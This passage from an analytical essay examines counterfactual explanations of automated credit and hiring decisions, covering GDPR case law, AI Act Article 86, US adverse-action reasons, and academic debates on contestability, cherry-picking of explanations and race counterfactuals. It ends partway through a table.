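Google implemented counterfactual explanations in its What-If Tool in September 2018, and IBM, Accenture and Vodafone South Africa also used them in products, according to the University of Oxford's *Increasing Transparency and Accountability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, a case study submitted to the UK's 2021 research assessment. The case study presents the What-If Tool as a way for ordinary consumers to understand decisions. But the Google description it quotes lists developers, product managers, researchers and students as users, and the broadcaster Sky said the tool was valuable to its data scientists. Such people generally already have access to the model. The case study gives no example of a person who used a counterfactual to contest a decision.

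### The limits that the authors concede

Counterfactuals do not provide statistical evidence of racial bias, because each describes one person's case, and assessing bias requires comparing how the system treats many people. Two applicants of different races may each receive a valid explanation about income even if the lender refuses far more people of one race than of the other. Wachter and colleagues doubt that any explanation of individual decisions would help much with this problem and expect large-scale statistical analysis to work better. They cite research by Nina Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues, which found that relying mainly on features people considered fair made algorithms less accurate and slightly more racist.

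A person whose counterfactual includes a change of race, as those of the two black law students did, can demand that the organisation explain why it used race. The counterfactual alone does not prove unlawful discrimination, because the law may allow the organisation to justify that use.

The paper also concedes that counterfactuals alone may be insufficient where it is important to understand how a system functions or the rationale of a decision. A person who contests a decision because she thinks the lender reasoned badly from correct data may need more of the rationale than a counterfactual gives her. In the Oxford Internet Institute interview, Mittelstadt said that people who design and deploy a system should ask why it considers a certain type of data. Wachter added that research on interpretability must continue, particularly for highly sensitive uses, because knowing what happened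 is not enough to ensure that a system is safe.

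## What European law now entitles a person to be told

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues proposed that organisations give counterfactual explanations voluntarily, because they believed European law did not require anyone to explain an individual decision. The Court of Justice of the EU, whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, ruled in 2025 that the law does require such decisions to be explained.

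### The dispute in 2017

Recital 71, in the GDPR's preamble, lists safeguards for people subject to automated decisions, including the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Article 22 repeats the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision, but leaves out the right to an explanation. Recitals help courts interpret a regulation's articles but cannot create rights by themselves. Wachter and colleagues therefore concluded that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to an explanation. They relied on an earlier paper in which Wachter, Mittelstadt and the philosopher Luciano Floridi pointed out that the European Parliament had wanted the right in the article itself but the final text omitted it.

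Articles 13 to 15 are binding and apply at different points. Article 13 applies when an organisation collects data from the person concerned, Article 14 when it obtains the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when she asks what it holds about her. For decisions covered by Article 22, all three require "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing. Wachter and colleagues took this to mean a general description of the system. A lender has to provide the Article 13 information when it collects an applicant's data, before there is any decision to explain, and they saw no reason to read the same words more broadly in Article 15. On their reading, the lender could tell her that it scores applications automatically from income, debt and payment history, and that a low score leads to refusal, but it would not have to tell her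 why it refused her.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles, two legal scholars, replied in the same year that information is "meaningful" only if it means something to the person who receives it, and that it must at least let her exercise her rights. They saw no important difference between a right to such information and a right to explanation. Isak Mendoza and Lee Bygrave argued similarly from Article 22 that a right to contest a decision implies a right to know the reasons for it.

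In guidelines revised in February 2018, the Article 29 Working Party, which then brought together Europe's data protection authorities, advised that a lender relying on a credit score must be able to explain the score and its rationale to the applicant, but need not disclose the full algorithm. France and Hungary went further and wrote a right to an explanation into their national laws (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, *The explanation dialogues*, 2025).

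### The refused mobile-phone contract

The case that settled most of this dispute began when an Austrian mobile operator refused to conclude or extend a contract costing ten euros a month with a woman known in the proceedings as CK. It refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D & B) had found her not creditworthy enough. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D & B to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. D & B went to court, claiming that a trade secret exempted it from telling her anything more.

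D & B had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting" in calculating her score. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found this explanation insufficient. CK then asked the City of Vienna, the responsible authority, to enforce the ruling. The city refused, saying that D & B had already met its obligation, although the company had provided no new information since the ruling.

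CK challenged that refusal in Vienna's Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what D & B had to disclose. The expert concluded that CK should receive at least the personal data used, the mathematical formula behind the score, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. With this information and the operator's cut-off, CK could have largely worked out her own counterfactuals. The expert also wanted D & B to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the information.

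A check was justified because the information D & B had sent CK, including a score, showed that she had very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

In 2022 the Vienna court referred a long list of questions to the Court of Justice. It asked what makes information "meaningful", whether the information must enable a person to contest the decision "in a real, profound and promising way", and whether the person must be able to verify that the explanation is accurate. It also asked what should happen when the necessary information includes trade secrets or other people's data.

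D & B had not itself refused CK anything. But the Court of Justice held in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if another company relies heavily on that score. An agency can therefore owe a person an explanation even though a different company refused her.

### A right to an explanation, for the sake of contesting

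In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that Article 15 of the GDPR provides "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result. The organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach that result. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible.

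The Court began by comparing the article's wording in different languages. The terms for "meaningful" stress usefulness or relevance in some versions and importance in others, while the English and German terms partly stress intelligibility. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. The phrase "procedure and principles" comes from the Czech and Polish terms for "logic".

The Court's argument from the purpose of Article 15 matters more for contesting decisions. The Court held that, where a decision is solely automated, the main purpose of this information is to enable the person to exercise her rights under Article 22 effectively, by expressing her view and contesting the decision. She could not do so fully without first understanding the reasons for the decision. Selbst and Powles had defended much the same link between information and rights. The Court also cited Recital 71, but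 only to interpret Article 15, so the recital did not have to be binding.

The Court held that an organisation does not meet the duty by merely sending a complex mathematical formula or describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It also cannot argue that its system is too complex to explain. The person must be able to understand which of her data the system used.

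The Court distinguished CK's access to her data from her right to an explanation. Article 15 gives her access to her personal data, where she can find any wrong entries. If D & B had withheld the credit profile it produced for the operator, she was entitled to that too. D & B also had to explain how it reached the unfavourable result, including why it differed from the favourable one it had sent her.

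The woman whose second job is missing from her lender's record can use the two entitlements together. She can ask for her data to see the entry of £30,000, and for an explanation to learn that the system used it.

### What the Court said about variations in the data

One paragraph of the judgment comes close to describing a counterfactual explanation. The Vienna court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficient for the company to tell CK how far a "variation in the personal data" it had used would have changed the result.

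This is a suggestion. The word "could" leaves the assessment to the Vienna court, and "inter alia" implies that other kinds of information might also be enough. The formal ruling at the end of the judgment, which states what Article 15 requires, does not mention variations in the data. If a lender explains a refusal clearly and adequately in some other way, it does not break the law by leaving out the £45,000, and the applicant cannot insist on a counterfactual.

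A single counterfactual may also not always be enough. The sentence about £45,000 shows that the lender used her income, but the lender may also have used her debts, age and postcode, and the Court requires that she be able to understand which data went into the decision. The Court's phrase "the extent to which" a variation would have mattered also suggests something broader than one altered value. A lender would be safer giving her a list of the data used and several counterfactuals. The Court did not discuss how to compute the variation, so the organisation still chooses the distance measure.

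### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice of the EU held that this rule was incompatible with Article 15, because a member state cannot fix in advance the result of a balancing exercise that EU law requires in each case.

An organisation that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must now submit the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court weighs the competing interests and decides how much to disclose to the person seeking the explanation. It may authorise full or partial disclosure, but it should not leave that person with no information at all.

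Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals in part because secrecy was one of the main obstacles to explaining decisions, and counterfactuals reveal little about a model. They still have that advantage after the Court's ruling, since a lender that can satisfy Article 15 with a few counterfactuals may never need to show a judge its formula. But the lender can no longer decide for itself that its interest in secrecy outweighs the applicant's right.

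### What survives of the 2017 reading

Contrary to earlier claims, the GDPR contains a binding right to an explanation, and Article 15 requires more than a general description of the system. Like Wachter and colleagues, the Court read Articles 13 to 15 as a whole, but it did not conclude that a person who asks after a decision is entitled only to information the organisation could have given her before it.

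"Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" has fared better on its more practical claims. It warned that even a binding right to explanation would cover few cases, and the ruling concerns decisions within Article 22, so an applicant cannot rely on it if a loan officer really makes the decision. The paper also argued that an explanation need not convey the internal workings of an algorithm, and the Court agrees that the formula alone would not explain the decision to the person affected.

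The complaint about long files remains partly justified, because the Court requires an organisation to make clear which data it used but does not expressly require it to identify the items that influenced the result most. If a system draws on 20,000 items, a complete list would hardly be concise, so the organisation will have to select or group them. A minimal counterfactual is one way to select them, and the judgment gives organisations a reason to consider it.

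### How legal experts judged the explanations

State and colleagues asked lawyers and academics specialising in the GDPR and automated decisions whether such explanations would help a real applicant. They contacted about thirty experts, received nine valid questionnaires and conducted six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each.

The participants had to imagine that they were advising a bank that assesses loan applications automatically. State and colleagues trained a model on credit data from southern Germany. It classified 81.5% of cases correctly, and the bank would refuse any customer whose predicted risk was not below 0.5. The participants read explanations of two refusals, one of a customer who was in fact a high risk and one of a customer whom the model had misjudged. The researchers used four methods:

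- Global SHAP shows how much each type of information contributes to the model's predictions on average.
- Local SHAP shows how much each entry contributed to one customer's prediction.
- DICE, a method for finding varied counterfactuals, gives altered versions of the customer's record that would have led to a different prediction. The study showed two in a table.
- LORE gives one rule that fits the customer's case and another that leads to the opposite result.

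Each expert saw global SHAP and two of the other three methods (DICE, local SHAP and LORE) for both customers. A small majority of those who assessed DICE considered it suitable for exercising the right to contest. Experts were evenly divided on local SHAP, and nobody endorsed LORE for this purpose. Global SHAP did badly, and one participant could not build a coherent case for a customer's creditworthiness from it alone.

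The same experts considered DICE inadequate for checking whether a decision was lawful and fair. One wrote that it let the consumer check that her data had been entered correctly, the use that Wachter and colleagues emphasised. Another thought customers would like it as a guide to recourse, because they could improve their creditworthiness and reapply, but could not see how it would help anyone assess the risk of discrimination.

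Most participants also thought the average consumer would find DICE unclear, which is a serious defect now that the Court requires explanations to be intelligible. The presentation may be part of the problem. Participants wanted the researchers to say more about what a counterfactual is and how they had chosen the examples, and a table of altered records is harder to read than the sentence about £45,000.

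Six people each assessed DICE twice, so the small majority in its favour is out of at most twelve answers. State and colleagues do not claim that their results are generally valid, and they found no method that clearly complied with the GDPR. In the questionnaires, participants raised no concern that the explanations would harm the bank's interests, such as its intellectual property, although some saw conflicts of interest when interviewed.

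### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision is not solely automated. Under Article 86, a person can demand an explanation from an organisation that based a decision about her on a high-risk AI system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

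Article 86 of the AI Act covers most of the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so its main use will be in cases outside Article 22 of the GDPR. For example, a job applicant may be able to use it if a recruiter read her score and then rejected her. According to Recital 171 of the Act, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, but Article 86 does not give them a right to contest the decision and does not mention counterfactuals.

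The date from which Article 86 applies is not entirely clear. Under the Act's original timetable, it was to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU then changed the timetable through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to its digital laws. It adopted the AI part of the package on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. A draft described in Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* postponed certain obligations for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the same date for high-risk duties under the final law.

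Article 86 is not in the chapter that sets out those duties, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026. But that chapter also contains the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. If those rules do not yet apply, an employer can argue that no system is high-risk yet and so nobody can invoke Article 86. A rejected applicant can rely on the article with confidence only from December 2027.

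### The proposed change to Article 22

The GDPR part of the Omnibus is not yet law. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal would have replaced the first two paragraphs of Article 22 with a list of the cases in which an organisation may take solely automated decisions. It would have let an organisation treat such a decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could make it instead. It would have kept the right to contest in the third paragraph.

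The Council, which represents the member states, appears to have dropped this change in its first compromise text, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *Digital Rulebook* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, lists no changes to Article 22 in its account of the GDPR changes, which is consistent with EDRi's finding but does not confirm it. Negotiations with the European Parliament cannot begin until the Parliament has its own position, so the original Article 22 was still in force in November 2026.

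The Council's position could still affect people who ask for explanations. Lewis Silkin reports that organisations could treat an access request as excessive if they can demonstrate that the requester has an abusive intention, such as sending many near-identical requests solely to cause harm. This should not affect an applicant who asks once why a lender refused her, but someone who sends repeated requests to collect counterfactuals and map a decision boundary might have to show a legitimate purpose.

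### Principal reasons in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, whether a person or a computer made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving her completed application. If it refuses her, it must either state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. It may not just say that she failed to reach the required score. According to the regulation's official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

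The commentary also describes ways of finding the principal reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. One is to name the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed. Suppose those people average 40 points for income, 30 for debt and 20 for length of residence, and a refused applicant received 22, 27 and 19. She is 18 points short on income, 3 on debt and 1 on residence, so the lender would name income first.

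A principal reason does not have to be a valid counterfactual. The applicant in this example has 68 points, so if the pass mark is 88, raising her income score to the average of 40 would bring her to only 86, and the lender would still refuse her. The lender also does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. An American applicant whose second job was missing from the lender's information would learn to check her income entry, but not whether correcting it would have changed the decision.

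## The objection that a true counterfactual may give no ground to contest

A lender can truthfully tell an applicant that it would have accepted her with an income of £45,000, and she may still have no ground to contest the decision. If her record is correct and the law lets lenders consider income, the explanation shows how she differs from successful applicants but reveals no mistake. Huang and Grote (2026) build an objection on such cases in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. They agree with Wachter and colleagues that counterfactuals take little computation and are easy to understand, but they doubt that a person who wants to challenge a decision will receive the ones she needs or know what to do with them.

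### Grounds for a review and grounds for a reversal

Huang and Grote define contestability as the provision of information that the person affected "can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked". They use "revoked" as shorthand for several remedies, including a review, a correction and a new run of the system. The information need not be an explanation. For example, a statement that the system was very uncertain about an applicant could help her case without explaining the decision. They say "as a basis" because her success also depends on laws and procedures that no explanation can supply.

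Huang and Grote distinguish two standards of evidence. Evidence meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious possibility of error, so that the organisation should look again. It meets the overturn standard if it is enough to reverse the decision. If the applicant with the missing second job replies that she already earns more than the stated £45,000, that should trigger a review. Her payslips, together with a new run of the system on the corrected income, would justify overturning the refusal. Huang and Grote's test requires only the triggering standard, which is the more lenient of the two.

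They call contesting backward-looking because the person wants to change a past decision, and recourse forward-looking because the person wants to change a future one. Someone seeking recourse may still study the past decision, and someone contesting a decision may cite a policy change that is about to take effect.

Seeking recourse and contesting a decision also put the applicant in different relationships with the organisation. A person seeking recourse assumes that the decision was sound and that the advice is faithful to the model, so the relationship is cooperative. A person contesting the decision assumes that something went wrong. The organisation has a reason to hide any error, because it may lose trust or face liability if she proves it. A lender that wants more customers has a motive to give good advice about recourse, but no similar motive to give applicants evidence they could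 use against it.

### A job applicant, a patient and a borrower

Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for low-skill service jobs, and an algorithm took his personality test results into account. The lawsuit over his rejection claimed that the results were irrelevant to the work and that using them excluded people with certain mental health conditions. Huang and Grote point out that he could hardly claim the employers had rejected him because of his results without the counterfactual that he would have got an interview if he had not scored badly.

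Behm also had to show that his illness had lowered his score and that it did not matter, or did not matter enough, to the job. He had reports from earlier jobs, where his condition had not affected his performance. Another applicant might receive the same counterfactual but have no such reports, because poor mental health had harmed her work. The counterfactual would be true for both applicants but would support only Behm's challenge.

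Checking the record would not have helped Behm, because his score was recorded correctly. Checking whether the personality test predicted performance in these jobs before using it would have protected every applicant, including those who never complain. Huang and Grote treat such testing as part of justifying the use of a model, which is the job of the organisation and its experts. Behm still needed evidence about his own rejection to challenge it.

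In their second case, a hospital uses a model to predict the risk of chronic fatigue from lifestyle and basic health history. The model puts Yaojun, a vegan, at high risk, and the explanation is that it would not have done so if he were not vegan. Diet is an admissible feature here because vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause anaemia and fatigue. But Yaojun can argue that this pattern does not fit him, because he has thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder whose sufferers tend to have too much iron.

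Yaojun has to make that argument against a model that is usually right. Suppose 95% of its high-risk predictions are correct, so the odds that any one of them is wrong are 1 to 19. To show that a prediction is as likely to be wrong as right, he needs evidence nineteen times as common among the wrong predictions as among the correct ones. Evidence five times as common would raise the chance of an error from 5% to about 21%, which might be enough to trigger a review.

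Yaojun can use the counterfactual only if he knows about iron in vegan diets, the link between anaemia and fatigue, and the effects of thalassaemia. The example is also less clear than it looks, because thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and tiredness, so the model's prediction may be correct but based on the wrong factor. The hospital could do better by asking patients about any diagnoses missing from their files before it relies on a prediction. Yaojun would then only have to name his condition, and a doctor could judge whether it made the prediction more or less likely to be correct.

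Aisha, the third person, applies for a mortgage, and the bank's system refuses her because it has recorded too high a debt-to-income ratio. The recorded ratio is wrong, perhaps because of a clerical error, an incorrect formula or outdated data. If her debt payments take 30% of her income and the bank has recorded 45%, she needs to be told that the system would have approved her with a ratio below, say, 40%. She can work out her own ratio and see the mistake, so she needs much less expertise than Yaojun. But the bank may give her a different explanation, such as that a larger deposit would have been enough.

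Huang and Grote recommend that the bank show applicants the record and ask them to confirm it. Their claim that this guarantees the discovery of any error is too strong, because a person can overlook a wrong entry, and an incorrect formula will not show up unless the record includes the calculated ratio. For a mortgage form with a dozen entries, the check is still clearly better than waiting for a counterfactual that happens to reveal an error. It is much less practical for the very long files that Wachter and colleagues had in mind.

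### Why so many counterfactuals are true at once

If the wrong ratio caused Aisha's refusal, then the statement that she would have been accepted with the correct ratio is a valid counterfactual. The evidence she needs is therefore always among the true counterfactuals about her case, but the bank has to select it from many others. For example, a system that would accept her with a €20,000 larger deposit would normally also accept her with €21,000 more, or with €15,000 more and a smaller loan.

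Huang and Grote call this the Rashomon problem, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. It arises within a single model, unlike predictive multiplicity, where several equally accurate models decide the same case differently. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) lists the widely varying explanations that ten counterfactual algorithms gave for one applicant in an Australian credit dataset.

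Methods built for recourse choose among these counterfactuals according to what the person can change, such as her debts or work experience. A claim of discrimination depends on inadmissible features such as race, sex and age, which people can change only with difficulty or not at all. A counterfactual selected for one purpose will therefore rarely serve the other. When the record contains an error, however, one figure, such as the £45,000, can serve both purposes.

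Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, describe a 65-year-old whom a bank refuses a loan. Two counterfactuals are true of him:

- He would have received the loan if he had been five to ten years younger.
- He would have received it if he had owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 more a year.

Age weighed most heavily in the decision. A method that keeps only achievable changes will discard the statement about age because he cannot become younger, so the bank will send him only the one about debt. He never sees the statement that might have supported a legal challenge, even though nobody at the bank intended to hide it.

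Sullivan and Kasirzadeh add that such advice shifts responsibility from the organisation to the person. They compare the organisation to a landlord whose building burned quickly because its materials broke fire regulations. The landlord could truthfully tell his tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had kept furniture and books away from the walls and installed fountains along them.

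Huang and Grote argue that a challenger should be free to use a counterfactual that is not minimal. In their example, Kenji would have got a job if he had had one more year of experience, which is the smallest change according to the employer's distance measure. He would also have got it if he had been white. The measure is open to dispute, as the law-school example showed, and Kenji's right to object to the use of race should not depend on it. They propose that any counterfactual should count if it changes an inadmissible feature and the decision's dependence on that feature is robust enough to trigger a review, but they do not say how robust it must be.

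By this rule, Kenji has a stronger case than the two black law students in Wachter and colleagues' example, whose counterfactuals changed the exam score as well as race. Those counterfactuals would probably justify a review, but they would be harder to use as reasons for reversing a decision, because changing race alone would not have raised the predictions to average.

Huang and Grote also note that a model can perform equally well for every racial group and still discriminate against one applicant, and that it can harm a group without harming each of its members.

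### Counting the combinations

An applicant who wants to rule out discrimination has to test more than one feature at a time. Huang and Grote describe a woman who is not white and did not get an interview. It can be false that she would have got one if she had been white, and false that she would have got one if she had been a man, but true that she would have got one if she had been a white man.

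This can happen with an ordinary model. Suppose an employer interviews everyone who scores at least 70 points, and this applicant scores 64. The system would give her four more points if she were recorded as white and four more if she were recorded as male. Changing either entry alone brings her to 68, which is still too low, but changing both brings her to 72, which is enough for an interview. Someone who tested race and sex separately would wrongly conclude that neither could have affected the outcome.

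With *k* inadmissible features, each of them can either change or stay as it is, which makes 2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2ᵏ possibilities. In one of these nothing changes, so 2ᵏ − 1 combinations remain to test:

| Inadmissible features | Combinations to test |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,023 |

The formula holds only if each feature has one alternative value. If a form records race in five categories, sex in two and age in six bands, there are 5 × 2 × 6 − 1 = 59 altered records for one person, instead of the seven the formula gives.

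Huang and Grote conclude that the work of providing enough counterfactuals grows exponentially. Computing is a small part of that work when there are only a few features, because a lender can quickly run an ordinary scoring model a thousand times and report only the changes that made a difference. The applicant cannot do this herself without access to the system, so she has to trust the lender to test every combination and report the results honestly.

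Someone who has access to the model may not need to try the combinations one by one. In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, Darwiche and Hirth (2020) call a decision biased if some change to protected features alone would alter it. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of facts about a person that guarantees the decision whatever else is true of them. Darwiche and Hirth prove that a decision is biased exactly when every sufficient reason for it contains a protected feature.

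One of their examples is a college that admits applicants with good grades if they also passed the entrance exam, are male or come from a rich town. Bob has good grades, failed the exam, and is a man from a rich town. The two sufficient reasons for his admission are that he has good grades and is male, and that he has good grades and comes from a rich town. He would still get in if only his sex or only his town were different, but not if both were. Sex and home town are protected features in the example, and each reason contains one of them, so we can use the theorem to detect the bias without testing combinations of changes to these features.

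Darwiche and Hirth's method computes a formula that captures all of a decision's sufficient reasons in time proportional to the size of the model, if the model is available as a suitable logical circuit. Researchers have converted some kinds of classifier, including some neural networks, into such circuits. The method could help a lender or an auditor with full access to the model, but not an applicant who has only a refusal letter.

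### Explanation hacking

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call it "explanation hacking" when someone searches the many counterfactuals about a decision for one that suits them. They take the name from p-hacking, in which researchers keep changing their variables or collecting data until a result looks statistically significant. A company might search for explanations that conceal bias, or give different people explanations that contradict each other, even though every explanation it gives could be true.

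*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines cherry-picking more exactly. An organisation with a procedure for generating counterfactuals and a rule for ranking them cherry-picks if it gives the person any counterfactual other than the top-ranked one. In the paper's opening example, Bob refuses Alice a loan and says he prefers explanations that change few features. He tells her she needed a higher income and two more years of work, although changing her gender alone would have been enough.

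A lender could hide the role of an applicant's sex by waiting to see the possible counterfactuals before choosing the rule that ranks them. Hinns and colleagues show how with the example of a woman of 30 who has a temporary job and an income of €25,000. She would get a loan if she were a man earning €28,000. She would also get it if she were a woman of 31 with a permanent job and an income of €26,000. The first counterfactual changes two features and the second three, so a rule that favours fewer changes would rank the first higher, but the lender could choose a different rule that favours the second.

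A lender that wants to avoid mentioning gender can say that it uses Euclidean distance. It rescales income and age to run from 0 to 1 across the records in the example and counts a change of gender or job type as 1. The first counterfactual is then √(0.3² + 1²), or about 1.044, from her record, and the second is √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²), or about 1.025, so the second now ranks first. Both rules are common in the field, so the lender's choice doesn't look suspicious.

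Hinns and colleagues find that outside auditors can rarely detect cherry-picking, even with full access to the procedure, because valid counterfactuals for one person already vary so much in closeness, realism and number of changes that the effect of deliberate selection is often indistinguishable from ordinary variation. They therefore recommend reproducible and standardised procedures over attempts to detect cherry-picking afterwards. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh also want developers of explanation methods to register their assumptions in advance and then keep to the method, whatever it returns.

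A fixed procedure stops an organisation from switching rules after the fact, but the rule may have been unhelpful from the start. For example, a lender could register a distance measure that keeps race out of nearly all its explanations and apply it consistently. Hinns and colleagues do not include the procedure's fairness in their definition.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh also propose that explanations should give the core reasons for a decision, the features that mattered most. Huang and Grote reply that someone contesting a decision may need a less important reason. Suppose a loan applicant loses thirty points for low income and four because of her race, and misses the cut-off by three. Income is the main reason for the refusal, but she would have received the loan if the entry for race alone had been different. An explanation that named only her income would be accurate but would omit her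 best argument.

### Whether "had you been of another race" makes sense

The counterfactuals that seem most promising for a claim of discrimination may also be the least clear. In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) consider the sentence "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied the loan." They doubt that it describes a coherent change, because to judge whether it is true, we have to imagine a Nora who differs only in race.

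Kasirzadeh and Smart consider three views of what race is. If races are biological kinds, one could in principle alter the relevant traits and leave the rest of Nora unchanged, but they regard this view as scientifically outdated and politically harmful. If there are no races, as racial sceptics hold, there is nothing to alter. Social constructivists hold that history and relations of power created racial categories. On that view, it is hard to see how Nora's race could change while everything those relations have shaped, perhaps including her schooling and neighbourhood, stayed the same. Kasirzadeh and Smart conclude that the usual computation seems to fit only the biological view.

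Kasirzadeh and Smart's other argument is that there is no neutral way to judge which possible world is most similar to the actual one. The closest world in which Nora is not Latina might be one where she has the same surname and address, or one where both are different. The lender's system might accept her in one of these worlds and refuse her in the other.

Matt Kusner and colleagues, who proposed a counterfactual test of fairness, had answered similar doubts by arguing that an experimenter can vary how others perceive a person's race without varying the race itself. Kasirzadeh and Smart reject this answer because people also disagree about what they perceive as race.

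A more limited reply is available when the lender's form has an entry for race. Someone can change that entry, rerun the system and see whether the decision changes. The result is a fact about the system, regardless of what race is. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh accept part of this reasoning. They argue that if a model can treat age as something that goes down, an explanation of the model may do the same, even though people only get older. They still suspect that counterfactual reasoning is misguided for race and gender, so Kasirzadeh did not abandon her earlier doubt.

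The limited reply seems enough to trigger a review. Nora can say that the system would have approved her if the entry had read "white", and the lender then has to explain why its system used the entry at all. She does not have to describe what her life would have been like as a white woman.

The doubt remains when the form has no entry for race. A system may still discriminate through other features, such as postcodes in a segregated city. Changing Nora's postcode tests only whether the postcode matters. To test whether race matters, someone has to decide which entries should change with it, and this requires a view about what race is and what goes with it.

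### Letting the challenger choose the questions

Huang and Grote propose that the person affected should be able to ask the system several counterfactual questions of her own, with help from a case worker. Behm could have asked whether a better score on the personality test would have got him the interview, and whether being of another race would have. He would not have had to accept an explanation chosen by the employer, such as the true but useless statement that he would have got the job with a doctorate. The proposal takes the choice of counterfactuals away from the party with a motive to abuse it. It also draws on facts that only the applicant knows, such as Behm's diagnosis and his earlier job reports.

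Sullivan and Kasirzadeh want less exploration of this kind because users and companies can search through candidate explanations until they find one they like. They compare this to p-hacking, but the comparison is less convincing when someone is challenging a decision. A researcher who tries twenty analyses may find a pattern that exists only by chance. If a system always gives the same output for the same input, an applicant who asks twenty questions and finds one forbidden dependence has found a real one, even if the other nineteen turned up none.

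The first of Huang and Grote's own worries is privacy. An outsider with enough answers might infer sensitive information as well as reconstruct the model. Protective techniques work only if the number of questions is limited, which makes the applicant less likely to find the evidence she needs. With twenty questions she could test most of the 31 combinations of five inadmissible features, but fewer than 2% of the 1,023 combinations of ten. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* predicts that firms concerned about intellectual property and gaming will also give people little freedom to explore.

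For inadmissible features, an independent auditor could reduce this conflict by running all the combinations and telling the applicant only whether any of them changed the decision. This would reveal very little about the model, and the auditor would not have to judge whether the lender had picked its explanation honestly. The audit would not help someone like Yaojun, whose complaint is about an admissible feature.

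Many people will also not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with an unexplained headache who knows her own habits better than anyone but cannot tell the doctor which of them matters. Behm knew that he had bipolar disorder but might not have realised that it was relevant to a personality test. An applicant who can ask only a few questions must also decide whether to start with her most plausible suspicion or ask about different kinds of features.

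Huang and Grote suggest giving people an extended model card, a short document about a model's performance to which the organisation could add the features that matter most on average. The experts whom State and colleagues consulted had little success with such averages. A case worker with legal, statistical and subject knowledge, who has seen earlier challenges, is likely to be more useful. The case worker could hear about Behm's illness and suggest the question about the test, but would need to be independent of the employer because the relationship is adversarial.

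That help costs money, and Huang and Grote list other drawbacks. People who are already privileged can more easily adjust their applications to suit a model, which could increase inequality. Disclosure may also conflict with business secrets, or hold automated decisions to a higher standard of transparency than institutions now meet. Huang and Grote answer that the rival proposals, such as having independent bodies certify models as safe, give the affected person no role. They do not say how much an organisation should have to spend to give her one.

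## The view that contesting depends on the review procedure

An applicant who finds the wrong income in her record still needs someone at the lender to read her letter, believe her payslips and reverse the refusal. Many lawyers and designers therefore think contestability depends mainly on the procedure, which sets who must review a decision, by what standard, and with what power to change it. Huang and Grote define contestability more narrowly, in terms of only the information a person receives.

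Suppose a bank and a credit union both refuse a woman a loan because their records omit her second job. The bank tells her that an income of £45,000 would have been enough, but its complaints clerk may check only whether the software ran correctly on the recorded figures. It did, so the refusal stands. The credit union explains nothing, but its reviewer must go through the record with every refused applicant who complains and can grant the loan, so she has a better chance of overturning the refusal there.

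A good review procedure can also catch errors that a counterfactual would not reveal. A loan officer may misread a correct score. A system that is right 95% of the time will be wrong about one person in twenty even if everyone uses it properly, and that person's data may contain no mistakes. If the organisation has to show that its decision was sound, the people affected don't have to find the fault themselves.

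The court ruling on the cancelled humanities grants is a real example of how contesting a decision depends on the review procedure, because the judge had a constitutional standard to apply and the power to order a remedy.

### Four models of a right to contest

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that the United States should give individuals a right to contest AI decisions, in addition to system-wide measures such as audits. They classify such rights along two axes. A rule states in advance what each side must do, while a standard leaves this to whoever later interprets it. Some laws mainly provide a procedure, and others also give people substantive rights, which determine when they are entitled to a different outcome. Four existing laws illustrate the combinations:

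| | Mainly procedure | Procedure and substantive rights |
|---|---|---|
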